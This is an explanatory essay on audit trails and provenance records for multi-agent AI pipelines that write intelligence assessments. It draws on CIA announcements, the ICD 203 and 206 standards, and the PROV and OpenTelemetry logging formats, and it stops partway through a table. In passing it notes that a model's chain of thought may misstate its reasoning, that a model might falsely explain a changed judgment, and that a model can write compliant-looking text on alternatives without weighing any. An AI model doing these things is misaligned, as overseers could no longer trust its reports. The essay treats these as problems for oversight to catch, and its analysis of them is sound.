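# Audit trails for multi-agent AI systems that write intelligence and policy analysis

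## How AI pipelines write analysis, and what accountability means

An audit trail for a multi-agent AI system is a record that lets someone outside the system check how it produced a report. Here, the reports are intelligence assessments and policy analyses, which officials use to learn about events in another country, or what will probably happen next, and decide what to do. Human analysts used to do all of this work, but software now does part of it. In some systems, several AI models each do a share of the job, from finding sources to drafting conclusions.

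A multi-agent AI system can easily save every search it runs and every message that passes through it. Whether these records let anyone hold the makers of a report to account depends on what the records capture, who examines them, and what "accountability" means.

### Agents, pipelines and logs

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text from a very large amount of writing. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and tools, such as a search engine, and lets it work in several steps. For example, it might run a search, read the results, refine the search and write up what it found. A pipeline is several agents that pass work to one another, mostly as text, to produce one report. Later agents usually work from what earlier agents sent them, without seeing the material those agents read. If a summary leaves out a caveat, later agents and readers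 won't see it unless someone returns to the original.

Building a pipeline no longer takes a programmer. AFCEA, a defence communications and electronics association, describes a Pentagon tool that lets staff chain several agents into one workflow with little or no code. One agent might summarise documents and another generate new ones. The tool is also open to the intelligence community, and users have built 100,000 agent tools with it. That figure doesn't show how many are in regular use or how many write intelligence.

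A pipeline's log is the time-ordered record of what the agents received, did and sent. Each entry is an event, such as one search with its results or one message from one agent to another. An audit trail is a log that its keepers preserve and organise so that someone else can check how the agents made the report. A checker usually starts from a sentence in the finished text and works backwards. This requires provenance, which is the recorded origin of an item, together with the steps and items that went into it. The provenance of one sentence might run from the editor's wording back to an analyst's draft, then to a summary, and then to a newspaper article.

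Logs often also contain a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. This text reads like an analyst's working notes, but it may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a government customer wants to know whether Country A will close its main port to foreign naval vessels within six months. The question goes into a tasking message, the text that starts a pipeline of six agents. A collector retrieves 60 documents, a summariser condenses them, two analysts draft conclusions, a critic looks for weaknesses in the drafts, and an editor produces the final text. The report contains 24 factual claims and 4 judgments, and its main judgment is that closure is "very likely". The pipeline's log contains 3,400 events and 1.9 million tokens. A token is the unit in which language models read and write, and averages about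 three-quarters of an English word, so the log is roughly 1.4 million words long.

This invented report has two faults that its readers cannot see. Three of the documents it cites repeat the same original report, and the tasking message names the answer the customer hopes for.

Counting the repeated documents as separate evidence inflates confidence. Suppose the port is initially as likely to close as to stay open, and a document of this kind is three times as likely to appear if the port is going to close as if it is not. One such document raises the odds of closure to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Three independent documents raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. But if the second and third merely copy the first, the probability is still 75 per cent, and an analyst who counts all three moves from "probably" to near certainty without any new evidence.

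The effect of the hint in the tasking message is harder to quantify. A model that has read the hint may look for material that fits it, or keep that material and drop the rest. The hint could affect any step from the first search query to the editor's word choices, or it could have no effect.

### Facts and judgments

A reader can check most factual claims when the report arrives. If the invented report gave a date for a parliamentary debate on the port, anyone with access to the cited document could check the date against it, though the document itself might be wrong.

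The main judgment is a different kind of statement. An analytic judgment is a conclusion that goes beyond the sources, such as the likelihood of an event. When the customer reads this one, the six months have not passed, so there is no outcome to compare it with yet.

Waiting to see whether Country A closes the port is a limited test of the judgment that closure is "very likely." The port could stay open even if the judgment was sound, because "very likely" allows for that outcome. The customer might also act on the warning and persuade Country A not to close the port, which would make a sound judgment look mistaken. And a pipeline that counted one report three times could still predict the closure correctly.

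What does work is to score many judgments together. The usual tool is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If "very likely" stands for 90 per cent, the forecast scores 0.01 if the port closes and 0.81 if it stays open. Scores over hundreds of judgments separate good forecasters from bad ones, but the customer has only one judgment, and a single score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

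In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers delegate their sensing and sense-making to a service because they cannot attend a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. On this description, factual claims come from the sensing and judgments from the sense-making. A customer who has delegated both cannot easily redo either, so at the time of delivery they can mainly examine how the producers reached their conclusion. This is why a record of the process matters much more for a judgment than for a fact.

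### What the CIA has announced

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into the platforms that analysts use, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts", he said, but it would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for argument and sourcing. He said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

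The first of those promises is hard to reconcile with its own details. Key judgments contain the most concentrated thinking in an assessment, and an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them has not done all the thinking herself.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Press accounts differ on the most important point, which is what people contributed. Defense One paraphrases the disclosure and doesn't specify the human role. The host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted". Politico called it "autonomous" in a story that Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relayed Politico's story but used "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written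 without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, stated outright that no human had been involved.

None of these accounts quotes Ellis to that effect. Politico does quote him on the future, when the agency intends to ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a fuller version of the Defense One story, adds that people would stay in the process, but this refers to the planned coworkers, not the report that already existed.

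Even the kind of document is uncertain. An attendee's write-up, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If so, the report may have been a write-up of collected information rather than a finished assessment. This is weak evidence, because the attendee was plainly enthusiastic and nobody else mentions the detail. The safe reading is that AI generated a report in some sense, and that outsiders do not know who checked the sources or approved the text. A good audit trail would show who did, at least to people with the clearance to read it.

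The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, circulated such material before the CIA did. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that it was already doing so in June 2025. The agency's director, Frank Whitworth, said it puts a standard notice on these products acknowledging that what the reader sees "has not been touched by human hands". The notice is a useful disclosure, but it does not let a commander trace how the software arrived at its result.

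Practice is still unsettled inside the CIA, too. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, reports in *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* that, according to Ellis, analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. A few months before his speech, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) described AI moving in phases from a tool to an active collaborator in *Emergent Intelligence*, and acknowledged that their ideas relied on substantial technical advances. Officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency have been more reserved about AI agents. In GovCIO Media's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value*, Major General Robert Kinney puts the whole federal government "in the very early stages" of mature capability. He says his agency still has to build up what it needs to test AI agents and monitor them continuously.

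The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), has since pressed for speed. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, delivered on 30 June, he promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and criticised a culture that had too often put process above speed. He also insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". Correcting course requires somebody to find out where a judgment went wrong, and Ratcliffe did not say there how the agency would do that when AI agents did part of the work.

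### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

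Under this definition, an actor who is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, is not accountable, because it has no obligation to explain itself. Releasing information to the general public does not count either, because the explanation has to go to a particular forum. That forum must also be able to do more than listen.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or stop at explanation and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". The forum need not impose a sanction every time. Consequences can be formal, such as fines or dismissal, or informal, such as an uncomfortable appearance in front of television cameras, and they can also be favourable. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example,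 can only expose waste and recommend a remedy, and they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. This matters for AI-written analysis because the people best able to read a log will probably be technical reviewers with no authority over anyone. Their work can still be part of an accountability arrangement if somebody with authority acts on it.

Transparency is a different thing, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Open records give a forum the information it needs, but as Bovens points out, openness does not by itself involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. If the agency in the invented case sent the customer all 3,400 events along with the report, it would be fully transparent and not yet accountable. Some body would also need the task of examining the record, the standing to question whoever ran the pipeline, and some way to make a bad answer matter. (Who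 that "whoever" should be is a difficult question of its own, since an agent can generate an explanation on request but has no post or budget to lose.)

A second distinction, from Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability*, is between accountability as a virtue, a good quality attributed to an organisation, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A supplier or agency that calls its pipeline "fully accountable" because it logs every step is using the word in the first sense, as praise. Testing the claim in the second sense means asking which forum receives the log and how that forum can act on what it finds.

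*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly work, keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences. It also cites the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A log can establish facts such as which agent sent which text and when. Causality is harder to establish from a log, because the order of events does not show which of them affected the judgment, and a log cannot assign responsibility.

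### Is the log the real product?

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (July 2026), written by people who build intelligence programmes, makes the boldest case for recording everything. It argues that finished reports have always been a poor way to preserve analysis, because they leave out the alternative hypotheses, the doubts about sources and how analysts weighed them. Analysts left these out because nobody had time to record them all, and AI removes that constraint. The main product would then be a searchable, auditable log, and the report would be only one view of it. The log would record each item's source, the system action that surfaced it and every analyst decision that affected it. Analysts would enter their judgments as structured data as they form them, including each source's reliability and weight, and nobody could revise the entries later. Once outcomes are known,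 the agency could compute Brier scores from the judgments analysts actually made and trace a failure to a particular weighting. The article claims only that this would make accuracy measurable and errors possible to diagnose, not that it would make anyone more accurate.

One objection is that a complete record may change nothing. A reviewer cannot read 1.4 million words for one report, so she will sample them and may miss the fault. The parts she reads may also mislead her. In the invented case, the log correctly shows the pipeline retrieving and citing three separate documents, but she may take them for three confirmations. The chain of thought may read like a careful weighing of evidence yet omit the hint in the tasking message. Even if she finds both faults, her findings may go into a file that no one with authority opens. A log could even do harm if customers trust the report more and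 check it less because they know everything is on record.

The two positions are closer than they look because the Cipher Brief proposal is limited to recording the judgments of human analysts. It does not let AI make those judgments, partly because a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. The argument therefore supports a log in which a named person entered each weighting. In the invented pipeline, no person entered any, so a log of its agents' steps would look much like the proposed log but lack the component the proposal relies on most. The proposal also acknowledges that the approach has yet to be proven against a long track record, even with human analysts.

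When people and AI draft together, it is also hard to audit the AI's influence on a judgment, because a log of the software's actions doesn't show how they changed the analysis. Generative AI can shape an analysis before drafting begins by affecting how someone frames the question and which answers seem worth considering. An analyst can read a fluent machine draft, discard it, write every word herself and still keep its framing. Existing tradecraft rules give reviewers little help in auditing this influence.

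One set of proposals from within the US intelligence profession would require agencies to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts used. It would also strengthen the rules on dissent and devil's advocacy and train analysts in how AI fails. Analysts would use several models alongside their own judgment, so that they do not all converge on the same answer. Audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews would let an agency examine how AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

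Some of these measures would help more than others in the invented case. With a rule on describing prompts, a reviewer should see the tasking message, with its hint, before the report goes out. A second model would help less with the repeated report, since two different models given the same three documents can both count them as three. An after-action review might well catch the repetition, but only after the six months were over and the customer had acted.

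## What intelligence standards require a report to show

A reviewer could judge the invented port report against a written standard that US intelligence agencies have shared since 2007. The standard came out of two failures. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, different agencies held pieces of information about the plotters but did not put them together. In October 2002, the agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from a single defector, known as Curveball, who had made up his story.

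In 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director's office (ODNI) to make somebody responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI turned this requirement into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which it first issued in 2007 and replaced with ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive binds only the US intelligence agencies, but a ministry or think tank that runs an AI pipeline for policy analysis can adopt it too, since the text is public and little of it depends on having secret sources.

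### The nine tradecraft standards

ICD 203 sets five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards, which detail what a report should contain.

A report must describe the quality and credibility of its sources, including how complete and recent their information is, whether they were in a position to know it, what motives they had, and whether someone might be trying to deceive the reader. In the Iraq case, officials would have learned from such a description that US analysts had not been able to question Curveball themselves.

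A report must also explain its uncertainty, and ODNI separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence is how strong the basis for that estimate is, including the amount and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. For example, someone who has inspected a coin and found no defects can have high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. To keep readers from confusing the two, a report may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that closure is very likely."

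For likelihood, analysts choose from fixed terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should use terms from only one of the two columns. If they use both, they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

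On this scale, the 75 per cent that one document justified in the earlier calculation is "likely", and the 96 per cent from three independent documents is "almost certain". An analyst who mistakes one original report for three therefore rates the conclusion two steps too high.

The terms are still fairly coarse. If a report says a port is "very likely" to close and it stays open, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64 if the term meant 80 per cent and 0.90 if it meant 95. A pipeline whose agents wrote down exact probabilities would leave a more useful record for scoring than the published term.

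The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post created after Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq, maintains the United Kingdom's common analytical standards. British analysts also use fixed terms for likelihood and rate confidence separately. Their scale, the Probability Yardstick, has seven bands too, but with gaps between them: "likely or probable" runs from 55 to 75 per cent, and "highly likely" starts at 80. The terms also cover different ranges from the American ones, so a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A pipeline that processes reports from both countries needs to keep the numbers, because a summariser that keeps only the words can change the judgment.

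Another tradecraft standard requires a report to separate information from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something the analyst supposes in order to frame or support an argument. If the argument depends on an assumption, the report should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. A pipeline can easily lose this separation. Suppose a newspaper reports that ministers discussed a measure, and a summariser shortens this to "ministers plan" the measure. The next agent receives an inference that looks like a reported fact, and it may label the sentence "information" because it has no way to notice the mistake.

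The report must also assess plausible alternatives to its main judgment, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious results. It should name indicators, which are developments that would make an alternative more or less likely if observed. A critic agent will readily generate three alternatives if instructed to, but they meet the standard only if they are plausible and the report weighs them.

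ODNI's standard for argument requires a report to put its main message first, support its judgments with relevant information and coherent reasoning, and avoid contradicting itself. The report must also acknowledge significant information that weighs against its judgments. A reader who has only the report can't tell whether the writer left such information out.

Each report must also state whether its main judgments match earlier published analysis, depart from it, or cover the topic for the first time, and make clear what new information or different reasoning led to them. This is difficult for AI because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and a supplier can replace one version of a model with another. If last month's pipeline wrote "likely" and this month's writes "very likely" from the same documents, the reason may be a change in the software,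 which is neither new information nor different reasoning in any sense an official would care about. A model asked to explain the change could easily attribute it to recent developments instead.

The remaining tradecraft standards cover relevance to the customer, accuracy, and the use of charts or maps where they help. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* criticizes the directive for listing relevance fifth, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, because analysts might conclude that it isn't a main concern. This criticism is a little weak, because the directive doesn't rank the nine standards.

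Under the accuracy standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgments that the available information allows, and they should not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong. The customer should also receive the message the analyst intended to send. This last part is hard to apply to the invented pipeline, where no person formed the judgment, but a reviewer can at least check whether the editor agent changed the meaning of what the analyst agents wrote.

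### What counts as proper sourcing

A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also from 2015), has more detailed rules on sources. It requires a numbered endnote when the text refers to a source directly, as in "according to", or when a specific judgment, alternative view or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's producer, its date, and enough detail for a reader with the right access to find it.

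The endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. In the invented case, this means tracing the three repeating documents to the report they share and citing that report. But an agent that never looks for a common origin can still produce three correctly formatted endnotes. An agent can also cite a newspaper article when it has read only another agent's summary of it, and a reader couldn't tell this from the endnote.

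Two further devices describe source quality. A source descriptor is a short account of what makes one source more or less credible. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take it from the source document and explain any substantial change they make to it. A source summary statement covers the sources as a group, including their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the key judgments, and which meaningfully corroborate or conflict with each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. Requiring them would better serve readers of AI-written reports, because the invented report goes wrong on whether its sources meaningfully corroborate each other.

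If a report cites a source that may change or disappear, such as a web page, a phone call or the transcript of a chat session, the agency that produced the report must keep a record of that source for at least one year. For a six-month forecast, this leaves about six months to examine the evidence after the outcome is known. If the report has a stated time horizon, a separate rule requires the agency to keep the source information for that horizon or for five years, whichever is shorter. Read literally, this rule would let an agency discard the evidence for a six-month forecast just as the outcome becomes known. The directive's example is the National Intelligence Estimate, a long-range assessment, so the rule is probably meant to lengthen the period.

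The one-year rule covers only sources that the report cites, not unused documents that the collector retrieved or uncited messages between agents. An agency could delete most of the invented pipeline's 3,400 events on the day of publication and still comply.

ODNI says sourcing should be sufficient for the reader "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". Analysts may add references for background or further reading, but not solely to show how widely they searched. *Show Your Work*, Pangea Research's practitioner's guide to the directive, explains that a reader with forty footnotes who cannot tell which sources drove the analysis is no better off than a reader with none. A supplier who listed all 60 retrieved documents at the back of the port report would be working against the directive, even if doing so looked transparent. The agency can still keep the full list elsewhere for a reviewer.

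ICD 206 covers only the types of report that agencies have designated, and only those that come from an agency's analytic component. If the CIA's first AI-generated report came from the part of the agency that runs spies, as one attendee's account suggests, these rules may not have applied to it. In an emergency, an agency can issue a report first and supply the full sourcing within 30 days. When an agency releases a report to the public, it removes the sourcing, so outsiders cannot check it.

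### Citing the output of an AI

ODNI wrote both directives before analysts had today's language models. It partly addressed this on 2 December 2024 with Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which applies the sourcing rules to public and commercial information and to the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from it. The standard covers generative AI and models that sort data into categories, and it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, as Federal News Network reported. A trainer quoted in that report says the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as purely open-source reporting.

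The standard treats an AI tool as a source, according to Pangea Research. An analyst who cites one has to give enough detail for the reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it, just as they should tell the reader what a human source could know and how reliable that person has been. The citation has to document details such as the model version, prompt and standing instructions, because changing any of them can change the answer. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist on a personal blog, lists the tool's name, the model version and relevant settings, the origin of the training data, and performance measures.

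*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's post for the data company Babel Street, reproduces a sample description of a generative AI source from the standard. The description names the platform and gives the whole prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*. The prompt lets a reader see that the writer steered the model towards one magazine, so the reader would not expect much on, say, recent politics.

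This works well for one person asking one model one question. The invented pipeline has a tasking message, role instructions for six agents, and many messages between agents, each of which acted as a prompt for its recipient. Citing only the tasking message would leave out most of what shaped the text, but citing everything would produce the exhaustive list that ICD 206 discourages. Somebody has to decide which prompts mattered, and the sample doesn't show how to choose them.

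When a human analyst quotes a chatbot's summary, the chatbot is a source and the analyst still weighs it, but in the pipeline AI weighs the sources. An endnote on the main judgment giving a model's name and version would identify what wrote the judgment, but not the evidence behind it. The agency would still need ordinary citations to that evidence and some disclosure that covers the whole report.

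ICS 206-01 is more directly useful on second-hand data. Pangea Research explains that if a provider did not create the information it supplies, the citation should include the creator, the location of the original and any changes the provider made. If a collector agent gathered these details for every document, it would be much easier to spot three articles with one origin.

Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's executive for open-source work, called the standard "the first of several updates" that the guidance needs, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

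### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The nine tradecraft standards appear not to have been amended in 2025 or 2026, though the public evidence is incomplete. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, still includes ICD 203, ICD 206 and ICS 206-01, under a notice that intelligence policies are being reviewed "for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' index, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, records 2025 amendments to other directives but none to these. However, it omits earlier technical amendments to ICD 203, on annual training and the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints, so the absence of a recorded amendment is weak evidence that none was made.

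Congress has been more active. A 2025 Senate bill proposed adding instruction on avoiding political bias to analysts' training in the standards and surveying analytic objectivity in each agency every year, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee's next bill would write ICD 203 into law, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That report also describes a review of how agencies label AI-generated or AI-modified intelligence, and an order to the Director of National Intelligence to issue guidance on AI agents. The House committee passed its own version in July, which would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel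 bill* (2026).

Putting the standards into law would make them harder to change, because a director can rewrite a directive with a signature, but changing a statute takes an act of Congress. This is a current concern. Myre (2026) reports in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that critics say President Trump is dismantling much of what the agencies built after 2001. Even as law, the nine standards would not require a log. The proposed guidance on AI agents is more likely to require one.

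### From standards to records

The table lists the nine ICD 203 standards in their original order, with the audit trail records that would help a reviewer apply each one.

| Tradecraft standard | Question a reviewer asks | Record that could answer it | Is an event log enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | How good are the sources, and are they independent of each other? | The cited documents, their descriptions and a traced origin for each | No. It lists what the pipeline retrieved, not what deserves belief. |
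| Uncertainty | What does the stated likelihood rest on? | The agents' estimates, the evidence behind them and the final wording | Partly. It can show a number and later changes to it, not whether the evidence justifies it. |
| Information, assumption and judgment | Can the reader tell which is which? | The report, with each sentence labelled and checked against its source | No. Someone has to compare the meaning of the texts. |
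| Alternatives | Did the report weigh the plausible rivals? | Drafts, the critic's comments and a subject expert's view | Partly. It shows which alternatives the agents raised, not which they missed. |
| Customer relevance | Does the report help with the decision at hand? | The tasking message and the customer's response | No. The customer's needs lie mostly outside the pipeline. |
| Argument | Does the evidence support the judgment, and did the report omit contrary evidence? | The report, plus every document the collector retrieved | Partly. It exposes unused documents, but a person must judge the reasoning. |
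| Change from earlier judgments | What changed, and why? | Earlier reports and a history of model versions and instructions | No. A log of one run has nothing to compare with. |
| Accuracy | Were the judgments sound, and did editing preserve their meaning? | Outcomes of many forecasts, and successive drafts | Partly. It shows the edits, not the outcomes. |
| Visual information | Do the charts clarify the message and match the data? | The charts and the data behind them | Partly. It can identify the data, but someone has to look at the chart. |

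No row in the table has an unqualified yes. Where the log helps, it usually gives the reviewer two texts to compare, such as the documents retrieved and the documents cited, or an analyst's draft and the editor's version. This is more useful than having only the finished report, especially for finding contrary evidence that the report left out, but someone still has to decide what each difference means.

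The tradecraft standards govern what a report shows its reader, while a log records how the report was produced, so an agency can meet the standards without keeping a log, or the reverse. An analyst working alone in 2015, with no record of her searches, could write a report that met all nine standards. A pipeline could log every event and still produce a report that describes no sources, offers no alternatives and puts confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. A supplier who is asked about tradecraft therefore cannot answer by pointing to the log.

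ICD 203 also regulates how analysts work. Its general standards require them to be aware of their own assumptions, consider contrary information, and keep policy preferences from influencing their judgments. However, the directive's reviews evaluate products, and a finished report is poor evidence of how an analyst worked. The invented port report could meet all nine tradecraft standards even though its tasking message named the answer the customer wanted.

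A log adds most here because it contains the tasking message, which the report omits. A reviewer who finds the hint in that message knows that the pipeline was pushed towards one answer, but she doesn't yet know whether the hint changed the judgment.

In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If he is right, reports could keep meeting the visible standards for some time while the thinking behind them got worse. An ordinary log might not reveal the decline, because it might contain nothing that looks like a fault.

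### Grading a model's drafts

ICD 203 requires every agency to evaluate its reports against the standards, and ODNI supplies rating criteria and reports findings to Congress. An evaluator could apply the same criteria to drafts from a language model. The CIA, by contrast, plans to have AI coworkers compare drafts with tradecraft standards.

A good grade would prove more for some standards than for others. A program can check from the text alone whether a report uses the approved terms, keeps confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, and attaches an endnote to each judgment. Judging whether an alternative is plausible takes expertise, and even trained human raters can disagree. Checking whether the report cites the most original source or leaves out contrary evidence requires looking beyond the report.

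A language model with the nine standards in its instructions can add a paragraph on alternatives, a list of indicators and a careful-sounding note on sources to almost any conclusion. Human analysts can do this too, but it takes them some effort, and they may start to doubt the conclusion while writing the paragraph on alternatives. A model can generate that paragraph easily, so the paragraph is weaker evidence that the alternatives were weighed.

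A better test would deliberately include faults in the source documents. For example, three documents could share one origin and a fourth could contradict them. An evaluator would then check whether the model's draft identifies the shared origin and reports the contradiction. Because the evaluator would know in advance what the draft had to disclose, a draft that missed either fault would fail even if it was well written.

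## Recording each step and protecting the record

To trace the words "very likely" back through the hypothetical pipeline, a reviewer needs to know which texts went into each step and which text came out. She can't work this out from a chronological list of 3,400 events, because several agents may work at once and a step can draw on something from much earlier. A useful log therefore stores the links between items as well as the items.

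### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) specification provides the standard vocabulary for such links and works for almost any kind of object. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a car or an idea. An activity, such as a search or an edit, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. This meaning of "agent" is wider than the one used in AI and includes both the summariser and the agency that runs it.

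In PROV, an activity can use or generate an entity, and one entity can derive from another. PROV can also record delegation, in which whoever hands over the work keeps some responsibility for the result. A log could record that the summariser acted on behalf of a named office, but a person would have to enter that because the software cannot observe it.

Derivation is harder to establish than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. The specification deliberately leaves open how to determine that a derivation took place.

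The graph below shows one hand-off from the invented pipeline. An arrow into an event means the event used the item, and an arrow out means the event generated it.

```
document 12 ──┐
document 27 ──┼─> event 1,200 ──> summary 9 ──────┐
document 41 ──┘   (summariser)                    ├─> event 1,310 ──> draft judgment
                  tasking message ────────────────┘   (first analyst)
```

Documents 12, 27 and 41 all repeat one original report. PROV could express this with a "derived from" link from each document to the original. But newsrooms did the copying before the pipeline started, so the pipeline's software had no record of it, and the graph shows three separate sources. The graph includes the tasking message, but the hint in that message may never have affected the result.

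*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents by adding classes for the agent, each tool it runs, each call to a model, the prompt, the response, and the model, with its provider and settings. These sit in the same graph as ordinary data and software steps, so a user can trace a final result back through a model's response to the raw input.

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors collect data on each layer of metal. A physics model predicts how several possible settings would affect the coming layers, and another program scores them. An AI agent passes the scores to a language model, which picks a setting, and that choice informs the decision for the next layer. One bad choice can therefore affect the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers. An engineer who finds a strange choice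 at layer 2 can look up the prompt and response behind it, then trace it back to the sensor data and forward to every layer it affected.

A report pipeline has the same weakness, since each agent's text becomes the next agent's input. The evidence for PROV-AGENT is preliminary. The live link between sensors and simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The test showed that the graph can answer such queries, but they did not measure how often the answers lead to the true cause of an error. One query is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's written response, which may not reflect what produced the choice. The first version also records only an agent's ID and name, so it could miss a change in the agent's configuration between runs.

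### What one event should contain

A graph can only connect what the events store. In a pipeline that writes analysis, a full record of one event needs nine fields.

| Field | What to store | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its name, its role and the version of its instructions | Which part of the pipeline acted |
| Model version | The model the software asked for and the model that answered | Whether a change of model could explain a change of judgment |
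| Full prompt | Every word the model received, in order | The hint in the tasking message |
| Settings | Length limits, available tools and temperature, which controls how much chance enters the wording | The means to repeat the step |
| Inputs | Identifiers of the documents and messages in the prompt | The links back to earlier steps |
| Output | The complete text, before another agent shortens it | Caveats that later steps dropped |
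| Tool call and result | The query and everything it returned | Documents that the agent found and ignored |
| Time | Start and finish | The order of steps, and which ones overlapped |
| Parent event | The event that started this one | Which retries and hand-offs belong together |

Off-the-shelf logging may leave out the most useful of these. OpenTelemetry is an open project whose formats many companies use to record what their software does. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* has fields for the model's output and standing instructions, but marks both as "opt-in", so a log contains them only if somebody switches them on. A supplier could truthfully say that its pipeline follows the standard and still have no copy of what the agents wrote. The formats also change, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", so an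 agency that archives its logs should store the format version with them.

One missing field can make a log less useful for auditing than thousands of missing events. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rules that a program can check. The verdict on each rule is "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". If a rule needs a field that no relevant event contains, the verdict is always "undecidable", however many events the log holds. Suppose an agency requires its agents to open the original of every source they cite. If the log leaves out the inputs to each prompt, it can't show whether the agents did so.

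### What software can and cannot log

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys this field and sorts the possible links into nine relations in four families. It also distinguishes three kinds of recorded link by origin. The running software writes instrumented links. A person or a model adds inferred links afterwards, based on a judgment or a test. An agent asserts declared links about its own work, for example by citing a source.

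| Family | Relation | Meaning | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software supplied an item to a step | Instrumented |
| | Generate | A step produced an item | Instrumented |
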